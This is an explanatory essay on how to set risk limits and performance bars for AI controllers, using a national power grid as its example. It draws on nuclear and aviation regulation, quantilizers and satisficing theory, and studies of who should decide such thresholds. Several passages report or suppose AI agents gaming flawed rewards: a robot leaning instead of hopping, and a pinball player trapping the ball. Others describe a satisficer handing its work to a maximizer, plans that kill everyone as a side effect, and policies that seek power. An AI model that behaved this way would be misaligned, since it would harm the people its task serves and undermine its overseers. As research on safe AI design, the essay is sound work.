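Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three regions. Risks above an upper line are unacceptable, and risks below a lower line are broadly acceptable. A risk between the lines is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. HSE set out the scheme for nuclear power, then extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

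*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the boundaries used by the UK's nuclear regulator. The risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

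Critics of ALARP call it vague and say it encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation. Putting a price on safety makes "reasonable" less vague, but people can still disagree about the price, even for the same reactors. In 1983 the NRC adopted, for trial use, a guideline of $1,000 for each person-rem of radiation exposure avoided (a person-rem is a unit of total dose across a population). An industry group had proposed $100, which it equated with $1 million per life saved. By that conversion, the NRC's guideline was equivalent to $10 million per life saved, ten times the industry group's figure.

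### Stricter limits for larger accidents

Most of these systems allow severe accidents less often than mild ones. The FAA does this in steps:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A small number of serious or fatal injuries | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

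A curve replaces the steps with a continuous limit. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested one for reactors in 1967, plotting the acceptable frequency of an accident against the amount of radioactive iodine released. For deaths, a common form is

F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ,

where F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, C sets the overall level of risk, and the exponent a sets how quickly the limit tightens. Suppose a regulator allows accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 10,000 years. With a = 1, it would allow accidents with 1,000 or more deaths once in a million years. With a = 2, it would allow them once in 100 million years.

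An exponent above 1 means that a thousand deaths in one accident count for more than a thousand deaths in separate accidents. The NRC's advisory committee proposed a mild version in 1980, with an exponent of 1.2 for early deaths, so that one accident killing 1,000 people would weigh about as much as 4,000 single deaths. The extra weight has some justification, since a large disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy whole communities. But it can also lead a regulator to prefer a policy that kills more people in total through smaller accidents.

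The level of the curve is just as disputed. In the early 1980s, the reactor company General Atomics offered two alternatives. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, one allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths and the other 0.1. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which acceptable frequencies for accidents with 1,000 deaths varied by a factor of 100,000, from 10⁻⁶ a year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 10⁻¹¹ for certain fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

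### How AI researchers adapt the methods

To advise AI companies and their regulators, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung studied how several industries set risk limits. They found three main approaches: studying the risks people already accept, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators seem to have copied other industries. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year, but if they copied this figure from one another, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right.

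They think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, because its benefits may not resemble those of any existing industry. As a precedent, maritime regulators calculated aviation's economic benefit per death it causes, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied that ratio to shipping. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery, for example.

Koessler and colleagues recommend choosing a tolerable risk, though they don't propose a number, then modelling how a system's capabilities could lead to harm and finding the level of capability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. Companies would then test for that capability, which is easier to measure than risk. Because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want the risk limit to inform decisions but not settle them. They also warn that a strict limit rewards companies for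 producing low estimates, and suggest asking separate assessors to judge each step towards a harm, so that no single assessor controls the final figure.

Industries' limits differ widely. In an example from the paper, a company accepts a 0.01 per cent increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon with its system's help. Suppose that is a yearly figure and one acquisition in ten leads to an attack that kills 1,000 people. The added risk of such an attack is then 1 in 100,000 a year. This is between the acceptable and unacceptable levels under the British transport standard, but 10,000 times the level considered unacceptable under the Swiss standard.

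Khlaaf and Myers West argue that risk limits must be set for a particular use, just as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design and not vehicles in general, and that no one can show that a general-purpose model is safe in the abstract. They also argue that developers have been able to propose weaker limits, and justify them by an arms race, because governments have not agreed on limits for AI. Behrens and Özcan likewise find that governments define acceptable risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, while AI companies mostly set their own rules.

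A guaranteed-safe controller partly meets Khlaaf and Myers West's demand, because its specification and world model describe a particular setting. A limit set for a national grid might not suit a hospital's power supply, even if both used the same neural network.

### Two limits for one grid controller

Suppose a single AI controller runs a grid serving 100 million people, and a national blackout would kill 1,000 of them, or one in 100,000. These figures are invented to show how the methods differ.

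The NRC's approach starts from an individual's background risk of accidental death, about 1 in 2,000 a year, and allows 0.1 per cent of it, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. If a blackout kills each person with probability 10⁻⁵, the largest tolerable blackout probability is

ε = (5 × 10⁻⁷) / 10⁻⁵ = 0.05 per year, or 1 in 20.

Aviation's approach starts from the accident record. Suppose the country has had one national blackout every 50 years, and that failures of control systems caused 10 per cent of them. The budget for the controller is then

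ε = 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 per year, or 1 in 500.

The accident budget is 25 times stricter than the NRC-style limit for the whole controller. If engineers also divided the budget among 100 failure conditions, as for Concorde, each condition would get 1 in 50,000. Comparing that figure directly with the NRC-style limit would make the gap look 100 times larger than it is, because the figure covers only one failure condition.

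The limit based on background risk is so loose because the Commission wrote its rule for the few people who live beside a reactor. Applied to a whole country, the rule allows an average of 50 deaths a year from blackouts. A limit on accidents that kill 1,000 people would be far stricter. Even the loosest acceptable level in the survey, one in a million a year, is 2,000 times lower than the accident budget. The operator's original ε of 1 in 1,000 would meet both calculated limits but is 1,000 times higher than the survey's loosest acceptable level.

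The accident budget seems the better starting point here because it uses the grid's own history. But it treats the historical blackout rate as acceptable, and people may have tolerated that rate only because nobody knew how to lower it. A regulator would also need a separate limit for large-scale deaths.

### What does not carry over to AI

Setting an accident budget requires a record of past accidents. Power grids have such a record for blackouts under human operators, but an AI system in a new role may have none. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem and had no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until 1975, when a major US study combined the failure rates of components such as pumps and valves. Developers cannot estimate a neural network's risk this way because it has no comparable parts with known failure rates.

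Identical copies cause a different problem, because they can all fail in the same hour. A limit per flight hour works reasonably well for aircraft partly because their accidents usually happen one at a time, and regulators can ground a fleet after the first crash. If every control room runs the same network, there may be no time to learn from the first failure. Aviation's rule on single failures would not normally allow such a design, even if its calculated probability of failure were one in a billion. The operator would need a backup that does not share the network's weaknesses.

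The curves can also allow infinite expected harm if the size of an accident has no upper limit. With an exponent of 1, each tenfold increase in the number of deaths adds the same amount, about 2.3 × C, to the expected yearly deaths that the curve allows, so the total is infinite even though the limit at every size looks strict. An exponent of 1.2 keeps the total finite, at about 6 × C. The world's population limits the number of deaths but not the losses to future generations, which Koessler and colleagues list among the things people must decide how to value. For extinction, a regulator would probably do better to set a separate limit than to extend a curve drawn for industrial accidents.

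### A limit that tightens as technology improves

A fixed limit gives operators no reason to become safer once they meet it. By 1990 the American nuclear industry had adopted a core-damage target of 1 in 100,000 for new reactors, ten times stricter than the official benchmark, and described it as a way to protect its investment. The NRC praised the target but refused to base new requirements on it.

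Under ALARP, by contrast, a safety measure that is too expensive today may become reasonable when its price falls. In the grid example, candidate C has a 1 in 2,000 chance of violation per year and saves 6 per cent of running costs, while D has a 1 in 1,200 chance and saves 9 per cent. If running costs are £1 billion a year and each violation costs £10 billion, choosing C over D gives up £30 million a year in savings and avoids an expected £3.3 million a year in damage. The cost is nine times the benefit, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is grossly disproportionate.

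Now suppose better batteries let C save 8.5 per cent without becoming riskier. Choosing C would cost only £5 million a year, about one and a half times the benefit, and the operator would have a hard time justifying D. The tolerated risk has fallen because safety became cheaper. A rising performance bar has the opposite effect, because it requires more output as technology improves. If competition had raised τ to 9 per cent, C would be ineligible, and the operator would have to use D even though a safer policy had become reasonably practicable.

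ALARP does not guarantee that risk will fall, because its test includes the value of the performance given up. If the batteries had improved D instead, raising its saving to 15 per cent, choosing the safer policy, C, would cost £90 million a year, and the case for it would be weaker than before.

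## The performance bar, and when raising it turns satisficing into maximizing

In the battery example, a bar of 9 per cent left the operator with only the riskier of two controllers. How high the bar was mattered less than how far it was from the best performance a sufficiently safe controller could reach. If that best performance changes, the same bar can leave plenty of choice one year and none the next.

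A set of invented grid policies, unrelated to the five candidates in the earlier table, illustrates this. Their performance is measured in points, on a scale where today's human operators average 50.

| Policy | Performance (points) | Violation probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10⁻⁷ |
| B | 60 | 10⁻⁶ |
| C | 70 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| D | 80 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| E | 90 | 10⁻⁴ |

Suppose the regulator sets ε at 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Every policy except E meets this limit, so the constrained maximum, J*(ε), is D's 80 points.

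### Four ways to set the bar

People can set the bar at an absolute level, at a margin above existing operations, at a margin above rivals that have no safety certificate, or at a fraction of the best achievable performance. These four methods give very different results when applied to the same five policies.

| Kind of bar | Example | Points required | Eligible policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute level | A fixed 60 points | 60 | B, C, D |
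| Margin over existing operations | 10 points above human operators | 60 | B, C, D |
| Margin over uncertified rivals | 1 point above E | 91 | None |
| Fraction of the best achievable | 85% of J*(ε) | 68 | C, D |

An absolute performance bar stays the same when technology or competitors improve. *A list of core AI safety problems* uses this kind of bar when it proposes giving a powerful AI system a handful of bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water. People either have enough clean water or they don't, and the amount they need doesn't change when a rival supplies more.

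Dalrymple's programme thesis includes both kinds of margin as tests of the programme's success. Because the final demonstration has to beat existing operations, Dalrymple looks for applications that already have a costly or approximate controller for comparison. A margin over existing operations starts out lenient but can tighten quickly, because each new controller becomes the existing operation once people adopt it. If the operator always demands 10 more points than the current system delivers and adopts the least demanding policy that qualifies, it will move from B to C to D. In the fourth round the bar will be 90, which no safe policy reaches.

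The machine-learning part of the programme has a harder test. A controller with verified safety bounds must beat "non-certified baselines" on both performance and resilience, at least in simulation. This is a sensible research goal, since the programme set out to refute the claim that provably safe systems cannot compete. But it would be a risky condition for deployment, because developers who ignore ε can pick policies like E, which may perform better than any policy within the safety limit. The operator would then have to relax ε or deploy nothing.

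A bar set as a fraction of the best performance depends on which policies count towards the best. Among the safe policies, only D reaches 90 per cent of D's score (72), and none reaches 90 per cent of E's (81). The programme thesis uses a far more lenient fraction in its strategy for international cooperation, which requires safe systems to deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. That requirement applies to the whole approach, not to any single controller.

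Setting the bar as a fraction of the maximum also requires some knowledge of that maximum, and anyone who finds J*(ε) by searching for the best safe policy will then have that policy available to use. A commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer*, a blog post about AI systems that pursue a goal without disrupting everything else, suggests stopping the search at 90 per cent of the maximum if it is known. Otherwise, the search could stop after a fixed number of steps or once improvement slows.

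According to the post, people usually choose a threshold after looking at what is achievable and how hard it would be. A bar stated as an absolute number may therefore really be a fraction of the best known performance. If the operator chose 60 points because the best known policy reached 80, it will probably want more than 60 once a better policy is found.

### Slack

The slack, J*(ε) − τ, is how far the bar can rise before the operator has to maximize. When the slack is zero, only policies that achieve the constrained maximum are eligible, so a satisficer has to choose as a maximizer would. The table adds a newly invented policy, F, with a performance of 92 and a violation probability of 10⁻⁶.

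| Situation | ε | Bar, τ | J*(ε) | Slack | Eligible policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bar | 10⁻⁵ | 60 | 80 | 20 | B, C, D |
| High bar | 10⁻⁵ | 80 | 80 | 0 | D |
| High bar, looser safety limit | 10⁻⁴ | 80 | 90 | 10 | D, E |
| High bar, after F's invention | 10⁻⁵ | 80 | 92 | 12 | D, F |
| Low bar, stricter safety limit | 10⁻⁶ | 60 | 60 | 0 | B |

A bar of 80 forces the operator to maximize in one case but not in the two below it. Loosening the safety limit and inventing F restore a similar amount of slack, but the looser limit allows a policy more than 12 times as likely as D to violate the specification, while F is one-eighth as likely as D to do so.

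The last row shows how a regulator trying to be cautious could remove the slack by accident. If it tightens ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ but keeps the bar at 60, the operator must use B, even if it is uneasy about how B works. A regulator who tightens the safety limit should check whether the bar still leaves the operator a choice.

Slack can also vary from day to day. In a storm, the best score that any safe policy can reach might fall from 80 to 60. A controller that must score 60 every day would then have to do everything it could to meet the bar, even though it has 20 points of slack in normal weather. The discussion of *Defining a limited satisficer* describes a similar case, in which an opponent tries to push a satisficer's score down and the satisficer uses all its resources to resist.

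Dalrymple's thesis calls for a backup policy that gives up some performance for a stronger guarantee and takes over when verification of the main policy fails. This works only if the performance bar allows for the backup's lower performance, for example by applying to the yearly average or by excluding the hours when the backup runs.

Slack in points does not show how many different policies remain, since a slack of 20 may leave only minor variants of D above the bar. In *A Theory of Satisficing Decisions and Control*, Goodrich, Stirling and Frost (1998) describe the eligible set directly. They give every control action one score for how well it serves the goal and another for its cost or hazard, and keep each action whose first score is at least b times its second. They call b the "rejectivity" and prove that raising it can only shrink the set. The designer has to keep b low enough for at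 least one action to remain. The test compares an action's two scores only with each other, so it doesn't require knowing the best achievable performance.

### Bars that a system can fully meet

A specification can "relieve optimisation pressure" only if a system can satisfy it completely. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore exclude open-ended scores for the state of the world and require any score to have at least a theoretical upper limit.

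A theoretical upper limit on performance may not relieve the pressure to maximize, because it can be higher than any system can reach. The probability of keeping the lights on cannot exceed 1, but no controller reaches 1. Dalrymple's cap of 98 per cent is lower, but how much pressure it relieves depends on how far the best safe policy exceeds it. If that policy keeps the lights on with a probability of 99.9 per cent, many milder policies can probably reach the cap too, but if its probability is 98.01 per cent, the cap relieves almost no pressure.

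Aspiration-based designs can set a maximum for performance as well as a minimum. The algorithm by Dima and colleagues is designed to keep the user's aspiration (the region of acceptable results) within reach. It first approximates the set of expected results that remain feasible from each state, using simple shapes called simplices (triangles in two dimensions). After each step, it revises the aspiration so that it is still feasible from the new state. For the grid, an aspiration of 60 to 75 points would admit B and C but exclude D, which scores above that range. A system with that aspiration has no incentive to find the ingenious strategies that produce 90 points.

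A target for an expected value can still permit extreme behaviour. Suppose someone asks an agent to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could meet this target in expectation by tossing a suitably weighted coin to choose between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming. Extra safety criteria have to rule out plans like this.

An aspiration, which sets an exact value or a range for the expected result, usually leaves many policies to choose from, whereas a maximization goal typically leaves only one, or a few equivalent ones. Requiring an exact expected result removes only one dimension from the space of possible policies, and allowing a range usually removes none. But if the user raises the bottom of the range to the highest feasible result, only the maximizing policies remain, and an upper limit no longer helps.

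### The price of a higher bar

A safety argument also needs an estimate of how much harm the selection could cause outside the specification. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) derived a limit on this harm for a design called the *quantilizer*, published in 2016. The design starts from a base distribution, which weights possible actions or policies by how likely a trusted source is to choose them. For the grid, the source could be experienced human operators. The quantilizer ranks the options by expected performance, keeps the top share q, and picks one of these at random according to the original weights. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's work, presents this as a way to formalize satisficing.

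A performance bar has the same effect if the operator samples from the trusted distribution and discards every policy below the bar. The share that clears the bar is q. Let γ(π) be the probability of policy π under the base distribution, and let c(π) be its hidden harm, which is never negative. Discarding the other policies multiplies the probability of each remaining one by 1/q, so

expected hidden harm = Σ (γ(π)/q) · c(π) over the policies kept ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(π) · c(π) over all policies.

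The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the trusted source had made the choice. The factor is 10 for the top tenth of policies and 100 for the top hundredth. Taylor also proved that quantilizing achieves the best performance among strategies that keep to the same limit. If the operator also discards policies that exceed ε, the bound still holds, with q as the share that passes both tests.

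*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's result as a guarantee about true performance, which is measured performance minus hidden harm. If the base distribution causes an average hidden harm of k, the quantilizer's average true performance is at least its average measured performance minus k/q.

Suppose the performance of the operators' own plans is normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that nearly all the plans meet the safety limit, and that their hidden harm averages 0.1 points.

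| Bar | Standard deviations above the mean | Largest harm factor, 1/q | Average measured performance | Guaranteed true performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 6 | 65.3 | 64.6 |
| 70 | 2 | 44 | 73.7 | 69.3 |
| 80 | 3 | 741 | 82.8 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 3.5 million | 101.9 | about −349,000 |

Raising the bar from 60 to 70 improves the guarantee by nearly 5 points, but raising it from 70 to 80 lowers the guarantee by 60 points while adding about 9 points of measured performance. At 100, the guarantee is worthless. Each additional standard deviation requires a larger sacrifice than the last, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out faster and faster.

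With these figures, the guarantee is highest when the bar is about 69. This partly answers the complaint that aspiration levels are arbitrary, because anyone who knows how the trusted plans perform and how much hidden harm they cause can calculate the best bar. The result is also fairly stable, since the best bar would rise only to about 77 if the average hidden harm were ten times smaller.

The harm factor depends on how far the bar is above trusted behaviour, and slack depends on how far it is below J*(ε), so one can change without the other. When somebody invents F, the slack at a bar of 80 rises from zero to 12 points, but the harm factor stays at 741 because still only 1 in 741 of the operators' plans reaches 80. A policy can therefore be far from the best available and still be extreme compared with what anyone with a record of running a grid safely would do.

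The factor would fall if trusted behaviour improved. Suppose operators learned from the new tools until their plans averaged 70 points, with the same spread. A bar of 80 would then be one standard deviation above the mean, and the factor would drop to about 6. But these plans would form a new base distribution, and the smaller factor would be reassuring only after someone established that the plans caused little hidden harm.

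Carey notes that as q approaches zero, the quantilizer picks the best action that the base distribution contains. Some critics conclude that a quantilizer is only a perfect optimizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits of information. By that measure, a bar of 60 allows about 2.7 bits of optimization, a bar of 80 about 9.5, and a bar of 100 about 22. The critics treat this as a reason to reject quantilizers, but it seems fairer to say that mildness is a matter of degree, set by the bar.

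### What the bound does not show

The factor 1/q is a worst case. Expected harm rises by the full factor of 741 only if all the hidden harm comes from policies that score above 80. If harm is unrelated to performance, raising the bar does not increase it, and if most of the harm comes from incompetent plans, a higher bar reduces it. Goodhart's law gives some reason to expect harm near the top of the range, but it does not quantify that harm.

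Carey tested the idea in three simulated tasks where the agent's measured reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to hop along without falling. In another, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximize the measured reward exploited it in all three tasks and did badly by the designer's standard. Quantilizers, which learned from the higher-scoring human demonstrations, did better.

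However, quantilizing clearly outperformed imitating all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, and only when the agent copied the top 1 per cent. In the other two tasks it did somewhat worse. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. These results support the claim that maximizing a flawed measure is dangerous, but they are weak evidence that the formula predicts where quantilizing will work well.

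A small average harm can also hide a rare disaster. If one trusted plan in a million causes £10 billion of damage that the specification doesn't cover, the average hidden harm is only £10,000 per plan. With a bar of 80, the probability of that disaster could rise to about 1 in 1,350, which is 74 times the operator's ε. The proof of safety would still be correct, because it covers only the harms in the specification.

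The guarantee also requires that hidden effects be mostly bad. Carey shows that the guarantee disappears if the measure can leave out unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms. Low-scoring plans might have large hidden benefits that cancel out the hidden harm of high-scoring ones, so the average looks fine, but a high bar would discard the benefits and keep the harm. In that case, only imitating the base distribution exactly has any guarantee. If hidden harm is instead limited, Carey finds that either plain imitation or plain optimization offers a better guarantee than quantilizing.

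Another problem, reported by MIRI, is that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, and the agent quantilizes each one with q at 0.1, that sequence can become 1,000 times more likely. A grid controller makes 900 choices an hour, so the operator would do better to sample a whole policy once and then follow it. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of this for Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It replaces the unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward, and shows that the resulting policy can always base its choices on the current state alone.

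The most serious limitation for a guaranteed-safe controller is that the operator must sample from the trusted distribution. With a bar of 100, it would have to go through about 3.5 million plans to find one that qualifies. In practice, a company would instead train a neural network to reach 100, and the network might behave in ways that no human operator ever has. According to Carey's restatement of Taylor's theorem, a strategy that chooses something the base distribution never contains can do unlimited damage. Policy F restores the slack, but it may well be such a strategy, in which case the bound would not cover it.

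It is also unclear how to obtain a suitable base distribution. An AI system that predicts human operators almost perfectly will assign nearly all the probability to one action in each situation, leaving hardly any variety to select from. If it predicts them badly, the variety comes from its errors, which there is no reason to trust.

### Choosing among the eligible policies

Even a low bar does not prevent the operator from choosing the maximizing policy. With the bar at 60, B and D both qualify, and a satisficer that considers D first will accept it. *Defining a limited satisficer* makes the more general objection that many kinds of dangerous behaviour are compatible with the usual definition of a satisficer. One commenter imagines an agent that has to make ten paperclips. If a plan that also kills everyone meets the target and comes up first in the search, the agent may well adopt it.

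MIRI discusses the related worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work, since maximizing is a very effective way to meet a performance bar. A quantilizer avoids this if its base distribution assigns very low probability to handing control to a maximizer, as it would if no trusted operator had ever done so.

The reply to these objections is that a bar only defines the eligible set. People can also specify how to choose from that set, and this rule matters as much as the bar. Goodrich and colleagues describe several such rules for control systems. Their "most accurate" rule takes the eligible action that best serves the goal, so it would pick D. Their "least liable" rule takes the eligible action with the lowest cost or hazard, which by violation probability is B. With a bar of 60, the first rule maximizes performance despite 20 points of slack, while the second leaves all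 20 points unused.

Random choice can help avoid extremes. If the operator draws from B, C and D with equal probability, it picks D only a third of the time. But random choice is only as safe as the set it draws from. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Moving left leads to a ghost and death, while moving right leads to either a cherry or an apple. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two times out of three, because survival leaves more outcomes open.

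"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to reach a wide range of outcomes, and proves that many kinds of decision-making, not only maximizing, tend towards it. The proof applies to procedures that are "retargetable", which roughly means that for every parameter setting that avoids gaining power, rearranging the parameters produces others that lead to it. Always taking the same action fails this condition, but uniform random choice meets it. If nine in ten of the policies that score above 80 do so by taking control of household demand, a uniform random choice among them will select such a policy nine times out of ten. Drawing from a trusted distribution gives more protection, because it weights policies by what careful people do instead of weighting every mathematically possible policy equally.

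A *maximum-entropy* rule spreads probability as evenly as the requirements allow. If every eligible policy has to clear the bar by itself, this is the same as uniform random choice. If the bar applies to the average instead, the probabilities depend on how high it is. For an average of 65 points, A, B, C and D can each get 25 per cent. For an average of 75, the most even mixture gives D about 65 per cent and A only 3 per cent. At 80, D gets 100 per cent. Satisficing therefore turns into maximizing gradually, and D already gets most of the probability when the bar is 5 points below the maximum.

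The rule closest to most people's idea of satisficing is to do no more than necessary. In the discussion of *Defining a limited satisficer*, a commenter suggests considering plans in order of effort and side effects and accepting the first that meets the bar. To darken a room, an agent would try the curtains long before it thought of putting a satellite in front of the sun. Formally, the agent solves

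minimize n(π) subject to p(π) ≤ ε and J(π) ≥ τ,

where n(π) measures effort and side effects. For this to work, harmful plans must score badly on n. Another commenter objects that disrupting the outside world does not always take much effort. A grid controller could save itself a great deal of trouble by cutting off the districts with the least predictable demand, provided it kept the interruptions just short enough to satisfy the specification.

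*A list of core AI safety problems* proposes a similar rule. Once a plan's score reaches the cap, the rule penalizes the plan for making the world differ from what would have happened without powerful AI. This gives the system a new incentive to control things unrelated to its task so that they turn out exactly as forecast. Dalrymple's remedy is to make the world model deeply uncertain about human behaviour. With no single forecast to enforce, the system should minimize the divergence by leaving people alone, but nobody has shown this at any realistic scale.

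Simple rules for avoiding extreme actions can also cause them. For example, an agent might have to end the week with 14 apples and be able to pick or eat up to six a day. If it tries to keep its remaining target near the middle of what is still feasible, it picks six apples on each of the first two days. If it tries to keep each day's change in its stock near the middle of the possible range, it picks none for four days and then has to pick the maximum at the end. Both rules look only one step ahead. Minimizing n too strictly also turns it into another imperfect objective, so some designers favour low values of n but keep some randomness.

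A rule that sounds sensible can undo the effect of a low bar. Goodrich and colleagues recommend removing any action if another is better on one measure and no worse on the other. They call the remaining actions "strongly satisficing". Applied to the grid after F's invention, with the bar still at 60, this rule removes B, C and D, because F outperforms them all and is at least as safe according to the proof. Only F is left, although there are 32 points of slack. F is the newest policy and has no record, and neither its score nor its certificate covers the specification gap. If the operator prefers B because people understand how it works, it will have to defend a choice that looks no better than F on safety and much worse on performance.

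## Who chooses the two numbers

An operator that keeps the familiar controller B when F is available has to persuade others that B is good enough and that ε is strict enough. For a national grid, at least six parties could claim a say in these decisions.

| Party | What it knows best | What it gains from a looser ε or a higher τ | What it loses in a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The neural network and the proof | More sales | Reputation, possibly damages |
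| Operator | Its equipment, costs and past outages | Lower running costs | Repairs, fines, part of the damage |
| Large customer, such as a steelworks | What an interruption costs its own business | Cheaper electricity | Lost production |
| Regulator | The records of every operator it supervises | Very little | Public trust |
| Affected public | What an outage does to their homes and health | Slightly lower bills | Income, comfort, sometimes lives |
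| International body | How failures spread across borders | Depends on its members | Its members' confidence |

The parties that know most about the controller also gain most from a lenient limit. In the first grid example, running costs are £1 billion a year and each violation causes £10 billion of damage. Replacing candidate D with candidate E saves another £50 million a year but adds about £192 million a year in expected damage. An operator that pays less than about 26 per cent of the damage still gains from the switch, and a company can go bankrupt long before it has paid £10 billion. A regulator has the opposite bias and may choose an ε that is too strict, because it receives none of the £50 million but much of the blame for a blackout.

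### Collective deliberation in the proposals

Dalrymple and colleagues, who want risk criteria to come from collective deliberation, argue that guaranteed-safe AI makes democratic oversight easier because outsiders can read and dispute a formal specification. In other safety-critical industries, they write, developers have to state every assumption behind the claim that a system meets society's risk limits, and a regulator or the public can then challenge those assumptions. This is a good argument for letting outsiders check a developer's reasoning, but it is less helpful for deciding how a large group of people would choose ε.

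Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme made that problem a research area, called TA1.4. In October 2024 it offered £3.4 million, about 6 per cent of its £59 million budget, for projects lasting up to 18 months. It sought tools for representative deliberation, methods of bargaining between stakeholders with irreconcilable goals and risk tolerances, and ways to elicit societal risk curves from the public. ARIA chose six teams, with subjects ranging from AI that follows the law to verification that protects a developer's secrets. Two of them work directly on collective choice. Markus Brill leads a project on aggregating conflicting safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads one on specifications produced through deliberation.

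ARIA then cancelled its plan to give £18 million to a non-profit that would develop the programme's machine-learning components. The TA1.4 call had named that organisation as a place where the teams' decision procedures could become bylaws. ARIA also dropped a second funding round for physical systems such as energy networks, though the first-round projects continue. The teams therefore have fewer places to try out their methods. Ammann still keeps the original aim in the revised thesis, where success means specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

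### Two methods for drawing the line

Brill's project has produced a theory of collective consent. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should permit when its members disagree, and mention the dispatch decisions of an autonomous grid as an example. Each voter scores every option and says which ones are acceptable. Society can withhold consent from an option if too few people accept it, if it imposes too much on a minority, or if a decisively better option exists.

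The rule for minorities gives each group a limited number of vetoes. Suppose there are ten dispatch policies, and a quarter of the voters live in a district that some of the policies would often cut off. Under the basic rule, the district can block a policy if all its voters find it unacceptable and all prefer more than three-quarters of the policies to it. If they rank the policies alike, they can therefore block the two they like least. Dong and colleagues prefer a variant that compares the size of the group with the number of people who accept the policy. Under this variant, the district can block three policies if everyone outside it accepts them. The variant also rejects any policy that fewer than half of voters accept.

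They tested the rules on five datasets, including election surveys, judgements of AI answers to ethical questions, and views about who should receive a kidney. A simple majority rule let through options that a minority could have blocked under the basic veto in 37 of 60 kidney cases. The basic veto rule admitted options without majority support in all 60. The preferred variant avoided both faults in every dataset.

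None of this yet gives a value for ε. The datasets do not record what probability of failure people would tolerate. The theory also assumes that voters answer truthfully, but a steelworks that wanted cheap power could gain by falsely calling every cautious policy unacceptable.

The third reason for withholding consent can leave a satisficer with hardly any choice, just as removing inferior policies did after F was invented. When Dong and colleagues added this reason as a test, the permitted set in the kidney data shrank to almost a single option. Without the test, the public decides which options are permitted and someone else chooses among them, a step that Dong and colleagues say is "decided downstream".

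*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), also funded by ARIA, assumes that each stakeholder has a minimum standard. An algorithm proposes a lottery over the available options, and stakeholders answer only yes or no. In one example with three options and three stakeholders, every option fails somebody's standard. A lottery that picks the options with probabilities of 25, 60 and 15 per cent gives the stakeholders expected scores of 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, just above their minimums of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. If no lottery satisfies everyone, the algorithm proves it, so the developer knows it has to design better options.

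The number of questions has to grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders, so the method would suit a panel of twenty better than an electorate. Lotteries are also an uncomfortable way to meet a safety limit. An operator that drew candidate E in just under one year in twenty, and the very safe candidate A in all the others, would keep its average violation probability below 1 in 1,000. In the years when it drew E, the probability would be 1 in 50, and a household that had accepted the average might feel cheated.

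### What experts say about who should decide

The best evidence of expert opinion is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The team invited 379 specialists, most of them members of a network that advises the OECD on AI and the rest prominent researchers. Of these, 166 responded and 116 finished. In September and October 2024, respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation, open from late July to the start of October, drew 45 people.

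| Who should set thresholds? | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |

The statement that companies alone should decide scored lowest of all 98. Conflicts of interest help explain this, since the statement that they can influence how people set thresholds scored 1.54, the second highest in the survey. The support for panels is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statement listed governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people as members, so almost everyone could find their own group represented, and it did not say who would prevail when the members disagreed. When asked whose views should count as input, the experts gave academic and research institutions 1.43, the people most affected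 1.04 and the general public 0.66. About a quarter of the experts who gave their occupation were academics.

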